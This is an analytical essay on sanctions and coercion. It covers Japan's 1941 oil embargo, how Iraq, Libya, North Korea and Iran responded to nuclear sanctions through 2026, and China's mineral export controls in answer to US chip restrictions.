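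Research on American motives suggests that the embargo was less decisive than it appears. Marshall (1995), in *To Have and Have Not*, argues that the United States was prepared to fight to keep Southeast Asia's rubber and tin out of Japanese control. If so, a Japanese invasion of the region could have led to war even without an embargo. Nakagawa argues that the timing of American policy depended on events in Europe, especially Japan's alliance with Germany in September 1940 and the German invasion of the Soviet Union. That invasion also affected Japan's plans, so the embargo and the war may be linked partly because the invasion contributed to both.

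Russett puts more weight on the American terms, which he thinks left Japan no acceptable settlement. Japan could get its oil back only by giving up what it had fought for in China since 1937. Its leaders suspected that the United States would then ask Japan to give up Manchuria and perhaps Korea. They also saw that renewed trade would leave them dependent on a country that could cut them off again, so even a generous offer of oil would not have fully solved their problem.

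But some leaders in Tokyo found the terms more acceptable than others did. Konoye was willing to consider withdrawing from China, while the army's prestige and political power depended on staying. Tojo feared that concessions might provoke extremists in the army to revolt, and extremists had assassinated several politicians in the 1930s. The talks failed partly because the people who could have accepted a compromise did not control the army.

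These explanations are largely compatible. Japan's ambitions explain why it was in the dispute and would not leave China, and its falling oil stockpile explains why it would not let the talks drag on. The embargo probably affected whether Japan attacked as well as when, because it turned a risk Japan had been willing to run into a choice it had to make within months. Nobody can know whether Japan would have attacked in 1942 or 1943 if the oil had kept flowing.

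### Four conditions present together

Four conditions were present together in late 1941:

- **A dwindling stock.** Japan had enough oil to fight, but less each month.
- **A substitute it could seize.** The Dutch East Indies produced about 55 million barrels a year, well above Japan's total use, and Germany had occupied the Netherlands.
- **Demands it would not meet.** The United States wanted Japan out of China, and the Japanese army would not go.
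- **A temporary military advantage.** Japan had ten aircraft carriers to America's three in the Pacific, but its planners put American war potential at seven or eight times their own.

The year before the freeze offers a rough comparison. From the summer of 1940, the Indies were vulnerable, and Japan was strong at sea and already at odds with the United States over China. The United States restricted steel, scrap and other metals but kept selling oil, and Japan did not attack. This suggests that the loss of oil mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, a month before the freeze, also changed Japan's position.

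A single case also cannot show whether all four conditions were necessary. Had the abandoned truce taken effect, it might have provided a little more evidence, because it would have restored some oil without settling the dispute over China. But it offered oil only for civilian use, so the navy would still have been drawing down its reserve while the American fleet grew.

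## Nuclear programmes under sanctions: Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea

Japan in 1941 had a navy strong enough to seize oil to replace the supply it had lost. Most governments sanctioned over nuclear weapons could not hope to win a war against the countries imposing the sanctions. They could give up their programmes, continue them openly or continue them in secret, and their choices provide much of the historical evidence on concealment.

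### Threatened and imposed sanctions

American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear weapons programmes that are already under way. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record is misleading because of a selection effect. Before the late 1970s, governments considering a bomb had little reason to expect American sanctions. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology, and Washington began to use sanctions regularly. After that, leaders who relied on the United States for trade or protection could see that pursuing a bomb would put these at risk, and most never started. The regimes that went ahead were insulated and inward-looking, so they had the least to lose and sanctions rarely changed their decisions.

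Miller tested this argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He concluded that the threat of sanctions has helped reduce how often states start nuclear weapons programmes, but that imposed sanctions have not stopped existing ones.

South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons work before the threat of sanctions was credible, and both depended on American protection. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after the United States made clear that the alliance was at risk. Taiwan promised to stop the same year but continued in secret until 1988, so dependence on the United States didn't rule out concealment. Both cases are better evidence about alliances than about trade sanctions, because each government risked losing its main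 defender.

It is hard to prove that a threat prevented something. Other changes in the 1970s also discouraged new programmes, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons. But if Miller is right, states that depended on the United States should have become especially reluctant to start programmes once the threat was credible, a pattern that a general loss of interest in the bomb would not explain.

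In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics studied states that had already started nuclear programmes. The data cover 1945 to 2012 and ten policies, including sanctions, military threats, the use of force, foreign aid and agreements to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. Petrovics measured each state's response by whether, in the following year, it expanded or reduced its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

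The data include 208 country-years (one country in one year) with nuclear sanctions. States expanded their plants in 16 per cent of these and reduced them in 6 per cent. In the 668 country-years without nuclear sanctions, the figures were 14 and 9 per cent. If the sanctioned states had behaved like the others, they would have expanded their plants in about four fewer country-years and reduced them in about six more.

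This small difference disappears once Petrovics accounts for the other policies and for changes over time. The estimated effect of nuclear sanctions on expansion is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds. Involvement in a militarized dispute had clearer effects, nearly doubling the odds that a state would expand its plants and nearly tripling the odds that it would reduce them. Nuclear cooperation agreements raised the odds of a reduction by about 80 per cent, with no clear effect on expansion.

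Petrovics concludes that coercion carries the greatest risk of making proliferation worse. The estimates support this conclusion for the use of force but not for sanctions. They also provide little evidence about military threats, because states faced them in only 26 country-years.

The sample suits this question poorly because 58 of the 103 reductions that Petrovics lists by country took place in the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These states had nuclear weapons for most of the period and probably closed many plants for reasons unrelated to foreign pressure. The main comparison contains 77 reductions, so at least 32 must come from these five countries. The finding on cooperation has a different weakness, since a government that signs an agreement on civilian nuclear power may already have lost interest in a bomb.

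Petrovics also used the results to estimate what would have happened if Iran had received the cooperative deal it wanted in 2005. The odds of a reduction would have been more than 40 per cent higher than with no agreement. States reduced their plants in only about 8 per cent of the country-years in the sample, and the same increase in odds would raise that average to about 11 per cent a year.

Petrovics's estimates are consistent with Miller's argument. If Miller is right, the states that start a programme despite the threat of sanctions are those that sanctions hurt least, so imposed sanctions should have little effect on average. But the two studies point to different policies. Miller's argument gives a sender reason to punish a programme it can't stop, because backing down could encourage other states to start one. Petrovics's argument supports offering a state with a programme lasting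 cooperation. Neither study measures how many other governments would start a programme in the hope of a similar offer.

### Why some states hide

*Seeking the Bomb* (Narang, 2022) describes four strategies that states have used to pursue nuclear weapons. A hedger develops the technology but puts off the decision to build a weapon. A sprinter builds one as fast as it can and makes little effort to hide its aim, as the Soviet Union and China did. A sheltered pursuer relies on a powerful country that tolerates its programme and protects it from punishment. Pakistan relied on the United States in this way in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. A hider tries to finish a weapon before anyone finds out.

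Narang attributes a state's choice of proliferation strategy to its security, domestic politics and exposure to outside pressure. Governments hedge if they face no urgent threat or can't agree at home on building a weapon. A government that wants a weapon now can sprint if nobody is able to stop it, or shelter behind a patron if it has one. If it has no protector and fears attack or sanctions, it hides its programme. Together with Miller's argument, this suggests that exposure to sanctions deters many states from starting a programme and makes those that start anyway more likely to do so in secret.

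States that hide their nuclear programmes have rarely completed a weapon. Of those Narang classes as hiders, only South Africa did. Secret work is slow because engineers have to avoid large purchases and visible buildings. If the programme is discovered, the state can be attacked before it has anything to deter an attack.

A target state can also exploit a red line, an act that a sender says it will punish, because announcing the line reveals how far the target can safely go. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew one at the amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent that Iran would need to enrich further for one bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of the uranium into reactor fuel material. But it also installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which shortened the time it would have needed to produce a bomb's worth.

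A red line can also fail if the sender cannot see the target cross it or is unwilling to act when it does. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea to stop it extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 2003, when the United States was occupied with Iraq, North Korea announced that it was extracting the plutonium, and the United States did not attack.

### Four cases

The main points of comparison are these:

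| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Libya, to 2003 | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | Oil exports | Oil exports and foreign investment | Trade with China | Oil exports and foreign banks |
| **Demand** | Declare and destroy banned weapons | Settle a terrorism case, then disarm | Give up all nuclear weapons | Stop enrichment, later only limit it, then stop again |
| **Belief in relief** | Low by the late 1990s | Fairly high | Low | Higher in 2015, low after 2018 |
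| **What it hid** | Weapons, then evidence about their destruction | Equipment from a smuggling network | Uranium enrichment | Enrichment sites and weapons research |
| **Outcome** | Disarmament, then invasion | Disarmament in return for relief | A nuclear arsenal | A deal, its collapse and war |

#### Iraq

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The attack removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq, which had been operating under international inspection, responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium.

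After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors destroy them. The embargo on Iraqi oil would remain until Iraq complied. Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. That summer, after inspectors began to find the hidden equipment, Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of the rest without keeping proper records. Iraq then had far fewer weapons than its enemies suspected, but it had destroyed much of the evidence that could have proved this.

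Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a "cheater's dilemma" facing a state that has cheated and now wants sanctions relief. It can keep hiding its past and risk getting caught, or it can confess, which proves that it lied before and gives inspectors reason to ask what else it has hidden. Iraq faced this problem in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials hurriedly handed over crates of documents and admitted that they had filled weapons with biological agents. The new evidence was valuable, but it also destroyed the inspectors' remaining trust in Iraq's earlier declarations.

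Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. Some had spent years under orders to deceive inspectors and feared punishment if they revealed the wrong thing. They kept documents at home or delayed inspections, sometimes against instructions to cooperate. This looked to outsiders much like a continuing weapons programme.

Braut-Hegghammer's explanation differs from Baliga and Sjöström's view that Saddam was bluffing and from Coe and Vaynman's view that he feared an American-backed coup. All three motives could have operated at different times. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems to explain more of the behaviour that hurt Iraq without helping it, such as clumsy obstruction while Saddam was trying to end the sanctions.

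The promise of sanctions relief was also losing credibility. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraq could still hope that France and Russia would weaken the embargo, but it had little reason to expect another painful confession to satisfy the United States.

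Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and didn't return until November 2002. They found no active weapons programme before the invasion in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of banned weapons. The embargo and inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but had not given it a way to prove this to the United States' satisfaction.

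#### Libya

The UN Security Council imposed its main sanctions on Libya in 1992 because Libya refused to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, a dispute unrelated to nuclear weapons. While the sanctions were in force, Libya expanded its secret nuclear programme by buying centrifuges and a bomb design from a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Libya didn't need a modern nuclear industry, because the network offered much of the equipment as a package.

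The terrorism dispute let each side test the other's promises. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion in compensation, and the UN lifted the sanctions permanently. Libya had therefore seen relief follow compliance before it announced the end of its nuclear programme that December. The United States lifted most of its own trade sanctions in 2004, after American and British experts had removed the most sensitive equipment.

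Qaddafi already had economic reasons to give up Libya's weapons programmes before the invasion of Iraq, though fear of being invaded may have hastened his decision. Libya had wanted American oil companies back for years, and it had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when nobody was threatening to invade. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq for the decision, and Libyan envoys did approach Britain about a weapons deal in March 2003, as the invasion was about to begin.

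Libya's programme was also becoming harder to hide. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed that they had penetrated Khan's network. Libya was still years from a weapon, and much of its equipment was still in boxes. Qaddafi gave up a programme that had little immediate military value and that he could no longer expect to hide, so Libya is weak evidence that a similar offer would persuade a state with a working arsenal.

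#### North Korea

North Korea had almost no American trade to lose. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it relied increasingly on China, which disliked the North's nuclear programme but feared the collapse of the North's government more. Narang classes this as sheltered pursuit, in which a state seeks nuclear weapons under a major power's protection. China never formally approved the bomb, but its protection worked because it would not let other countries cut off enough food and fuel to threaten the regime.

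In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for American fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors confirmed the freeze, but the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium plants.

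A new statement of principles in September 2005 promised energy aid and better relations in return for disarmament. That same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and local authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds there. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Petrovics treats the test as a case of coercion backfiring. The timing fits, but North Korea had already restarted its plutonium plants and declared itself a nuclear power before the Treasury acted, so the pressure may have influenced when it tested more than whether it built a weapon.

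The UN imposed its broadest nuclear sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test, and by the end of 2017 the country had conducted five more. The Security Council then banned most of its exports and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. The oil limit came close to cutting off an essential input, but North Korea could evade it by transferring fuel between ships at sea, and China controlled the main legal supply. The country suffered badly, but it did not face a fixed deadline like the one Japan's navy had faced.

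The sanctions may have helped persuade North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, to negotiate, since he asked for relief when he met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to close the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the UN lifted its most damaging sanctions. The United States wanted more, partly because it believed that North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere, and the meeting ended without a deal. The hidden plants would have let Kim keep some enrichment capacity after a partial agreement, but they also made Washington less willing to accept one.

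In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment hall that it had built in secret. The disclosure fits Green and Long's argument that states reveal a capability when opponents can do little to counter it. North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then, and the visit showed the United States that the country could make material for more.

Libya's fate strengthened North Korea's doubts about security guarantees. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 deal as a trick to disarm a country before attacking it, though the ministry had an obvious interest in saying so. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices by then, so what happened to Libya can't explain why the North wanted the bomb, but it does help explain why later offers of a guarantee carried so little weight.

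### Iran under sanctions

Iranian exiles exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had also run a secret weapons research programme, which US intelligence agencies believe it halted in 2003. According to Cyprus Mail's *Amateur spies for hire* (2026), the US director of national intelligence still reported in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

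The Security Council had not yet sanctioned Iran when it built Natanz, so UN sanctions can't explain why it hid the plant. Iran did face American sanctions, and its leaders had seen Israel bomb Osirak. Work at Fordow began around the time of the first UN sanctions in 2006, but also amid public discussion of air strikes. Iran built Fordow deep inside a mountain, which offers protection from bombs and suggests that it feared an attack as well as sanctions.

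Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then restarted its programme as the talks failed in 2005. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council first told Iran to stop, and imposed sanctions when it refused. Petrovics links the restart to new UN sanctions, but these came too late to have caused it. The failed talks or the threat of sanctions might have provoked it instead.

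Pressure on Iran increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying its oil and American sanctions shut it out of much of the international banking system. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Iran nevertheless increased its installed centrifuges to about 19,000 by late 2013, from a few hundred when the UN sanctions began.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept very close inspection, in return for the suspension of nuclear sanctions. The deal is some of the best evidence that severe sanctions can lead a rival to bargain. Sanctions probably made Iran more willing to accept limits, but the states imposing them also dropped their demand that Iran stop enrichment altogether, which Iran had refused to do under the same pressure.

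President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The next two years best isolate the effect of sanctions, because no attack damaged an Iranian nuclear site during that time. Iran stayed within the limits for a year, then broke them in small, announced steps, enriching to 4.5 per cent and resuming enrichment at Fordow. Inspectors kept the access they had under the deal.

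Iran's response outside the nuclear programme was more violent. In May 2019 the United States ended the last exemptions from its sanctions on buying Iranian oil. Over the following months, explosions damaged tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, Iran shot down an American drone, and a drone and missile attack briefly halved Saudi Arabia's oil output. The United States blamed Iran for all of these attacks, but Iran admitted only to shooting down the drone. If the American account is right, Iran responded to a near-total block on its main export with limited force, mostly in ways it could deny.

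Sanctions had already weakened the deal by July 2020, but their effect is harder to isolate from then on because Iran took its most dangerous steps soon after sabotage and assassination. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz that month, and a remote-controlled machine gun killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist in November. Iran's parliament responded within days with a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and reduced inspectors' access. After another explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching to 60 per cent. Most reports attributed all three attacks to Israel.

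| Period | Main pressure | Highest enrichment | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 – June 2020 | American sanctions | 4.5% | Full access under the 2015 deal |
| July 2020 – early June 2025 | Sanctions, sabotage and assassination | 60% | Regular visits, but fewer powers and cameras |
| June 2025 – February 2026 | Air strikes, then renewed UN sanctions | Unknown | Some undamaged sites |
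| From late February 2026 | War, a naval blockade and more sanctions | Unknown | Very limited; only the Bushehr power plant by November |

Although Iran reduced inspectors' access in 2021, they were still visiting its sites almost daily before June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's (2026) Arabic-language account of the IAEA's latest findings. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes as enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025) notes that the step from 60 to 90 is the quickest and easiest. Iran had come close to making bomb material, mostly in view of inspectors and without openly deciding to build a bomb.

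Iran had not been fully open. The IAEA spent years asking about traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain them. Iran faced a version of Iraq's dilemma, since an honest answer might have required it to admit to old weapons work. On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day.

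### Iran after the 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, before that visit could take place, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since.

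Access to the other sites recovered somewhat. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, and by November the agency reported that it had visited many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). By then the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal had returned, because Iran and the Western powers had failed to agree on how to revive the deal. On 20 November the agency's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

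Iran closed the bombed sites about three months before the UN sanctions returned, so those sanctions can't have caused the closure. The end of the Cairo agreement is more plausibly a response to diplomatic pressure, including the board's vote and perhaps the sanctions. Iran had also spent seven years under renewed American sanctions without shutting inspectors out of its main enrichment plants. This is fairly strong evidence that the attacks caused most of the loss of international knowledge about the programme, although they also destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

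Iran says its damaged facilities are unsafe to visit. Britain, France, Germany and the United States replied in November 2026 that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language report on a new mountain facility (2026). Iran also has a military reason to refuse inspections. Inspectors would learn which tunnels and machines had survived, and anyone who obtained that information could use it to plan another attack. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts such a refusal whether or not Iran is trying to build a bomb.

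Iran has since made its uranium harder to reach. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) describes an Israeli assessment that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into deep tunnels near Natanz in autumn 2025. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, June 2026) cites a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances to its stockpile. This would help keep out foreign troops, but it could also support a claim that Iran can't hand the uranium over.

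Satellite images show Iran rapidly building another fortified site between Isfahan and Natanz. The research institute that published the images doesn't know the site's purpose but can't rule out a nuclear one, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026). Iran builds many underground sites for missiles and other weapons, so the construction is weak evidence of a hidden nuclear plant.

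The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. Neither a ceasefire in April nor an agreement in June produced a settlement. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Iran's president said his country would accept verification only as part of a wider agreement.

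By 13 November, the IAEA could not say where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel complex that the 2025 strikes had targeted. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but no other key facility. The agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, but it had no evidence that Iran had done so.

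The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, but it has not been able to check this since the 2025 strikes. It also can't account for about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in early December that the United States knew where all the enriched uranium was, according to the Russian news site Vesti.ru (2026). If he is right, Iran is hiding less from American intelligence than from the IAEA. But satellites and informants can't measure the contents of a sealed container, and other governments can't check what the CIA knows.

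Iran told the IAEA that talks about inspections could not resume while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iranian officials also want a permanent end to the war first. Because these conditions concern Iran's security, lifting sanctions alone would probably not restore inspections, though it might have before the strikes.

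*Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that Trump expects a naval blockade and economic hardship to win nuclear concessions from Iran, and has held off from renewed large-scale bombing. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, by early December Iran had loaded no oil onto tankers since 25 August. The International Monetary Fund expects Iran's economy to shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* (Al-Sharif, 2026).

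Iran has responded with force as well as defiance. Okaz cites a count of 33 Iranian attacks on ships in November, and an American official called the attacks a desperate reaction to the blockade and new sanctions. We can't tell from them how Iran would respond to sanctions alone, because a blockade is itself a use of force and Iran and the United States were already at war. Iran's limited attacks in 2019 are better evidence of how it would respond to sanctions alone.

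Iran's top security official says the enriched uranium will stay in the country. Al-Sharif reports that Iran's parliament has been considering a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that some supporters also want Iran to drop its long-standing policy against building nuclear weapons. Leaving the treaty would end Iran's legal duty under it to admit inspectors. But Iran's enemies might treat a public withdrawal as a reason to attack, so Iran has some reason to remain a member while keeping the inspectors out.

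## How Beijing has answered chip controls since 2022

Unlike Iraq, Libya and North Korea, China can withhold a good deal that the United States needs. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and it dominates the supply of several other minerals that American manufacturers buy. The United States has repeatedly tightened its limits on advanced chips since October 2022, and Beijing has replied most forcefully by restricting these minerals.

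### The first rules, 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of high-performance chips and chipmaking machinery to China. Beijing's first responses were fairly mild. It challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American memory company.

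In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, the first metals it targeted in its dispute with the United States and Europe over chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Licensing is more flexible than a ban because officials can approve, delay or refuse each shipment without announcing a new policy.

The American rules of 2022 covered a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China powerful chips with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through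 third parties.

Three days later China announced stricter export licensing for graphite, which battery makers need. Beijing said that neither the metals controls nor the graphite controls targeted any particular country, so the case for calling them retaliation rests mostly on their timing.

### The minerals ban of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies can't supply with American goods without a licence.

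China replied the next day with a general ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, stricter checks on graphite, and a ban on selling any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. For the first time, China also prohibited companies in other countries from passing the banned minerals on to American buyers, according to WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025).

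On the same day, four Chinese industry associations, including those for carmakers and chipmakers, urged domestic firms to be cautious about American chips. According to WilmerHale, Chinese regulators also reopened their approval of an American chip company's merger. They had approved the deal on condition that the company remain a reliable supplier to Chinese customers, which it could not do while obeying American export controls.

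The Biden administration did not loosen its chip controls in response to the ban. Six weeks later, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled sales of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths are metals used in the powerful magnets found in cars, aircraft and missiles. China put seven of them under export control in April 2025 in response to President Trump's new tariffs, not to chip controls. The two disputes merged in May. After the Commerce Department issued guidance on the use of Huawei's AI chips, China stopped all rare earth exports, according to CSIS. The halt affected every country that bought them.

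Washington answered by restricting exports of chip-design software and of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no obvious military importance. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments agreed that China would license rare earth exports again, and that the United States would lift its new restrictions and allow sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. CSIS thinks that Washington also agreed, at least implicitly, to hold back from new controls.

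The restriction on design software lasted only a few weeks, but Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies and stayed interested in them after the American products returned. A brief cutoff can therefore cause lasting substitution, because the target learns that the sender might impose another.

The June deal broke down within four months. On 29 September BIS issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

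Ten days later China announced its broadest controls so far, adding five more rare earths, battery materials and production equipment. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad. A foreign manufacturer could need a Chinese licence to export a covered product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. Another provision was a 50 per cent ownership rule much like the American one. A Chinese spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the affiliates rule, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025).

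Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for American buyers of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025). China also suspended the minerals ban of December 2024 until 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*. China kept its basic licensing system and the ban on sales to the American military, so it could still slow shipments during the truce.

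The truce visibly affected American policy. By CSIS's count, the United States added 154 Chinese companies to the Entity List in 2023 and 264 in 2024. As of July 2026, it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Reuters sources cited in The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, the Commerce Department had also held back from listing the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions. China's threat to rare earth supplies had probably achieved more than its formal protests.

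### The H200 chips that Beijing held back

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip much stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. Under a BIS rule of 13 January 2026, officials would review each licence application for the H200 or AMD's comparable MI325X case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse it.

*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the conditions for selling advanced AI chips to China. Sellers had to keep the computing power they exported to China below half of what they shipped to American customers, show that exports would not delay American orders, and have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. The US government took a share of each sale through a 25 per cent tariff on chips that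 passed through the United States.

By mid-January, Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing Nvidia's H200 chips, and officials had told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown. On 22 April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. He said the Chinese government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

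In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures that seemed to contradict him. They showed that BIS had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies.

The two statements are compatible because an approval allows a sale but does not mean that one has taken place. The committee's records mark several large approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that the committee also counted AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and included licences granted up to 11 May, nearly three weeks after Lutnick spoke.

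In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few". Nvidia said in November that it had made limited shipments and had since stopped, despite holding approvals. The total delivered is unknown, but no available evidence suggests it came close to 880,000.

Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, since members of Congress were accusing his department of arming a rival. Sources told Reuters that disagreements over terms in both capitals had held up sales. But the January reports of a customs halt and instructions to companies support his account that Beijing was partly responsible for the delay.

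Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, roughly four times the number approved, so they evidently expected strong demand from Chinese companies. The reluctance came from Beijing, which turned away much of this relief, although models of sanctions usually assume that a target wants relief and doubts whether it will come. Morgan and Kobayashi's argument about one-time costs helps explain Beijing's decision. China had already spent heavily on replacing American chips, and renewed imports would have taken customers from the firms it was paying to develop the replacements.

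Chinese companies could also rent better chips in foreign data centres, so Beijing lost less by refusing the H200. The next American rule targeted these rentals.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS first moved against chips bought by Chinese companies abroad. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences for advanced chips even for their subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. The state-run newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, noted that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

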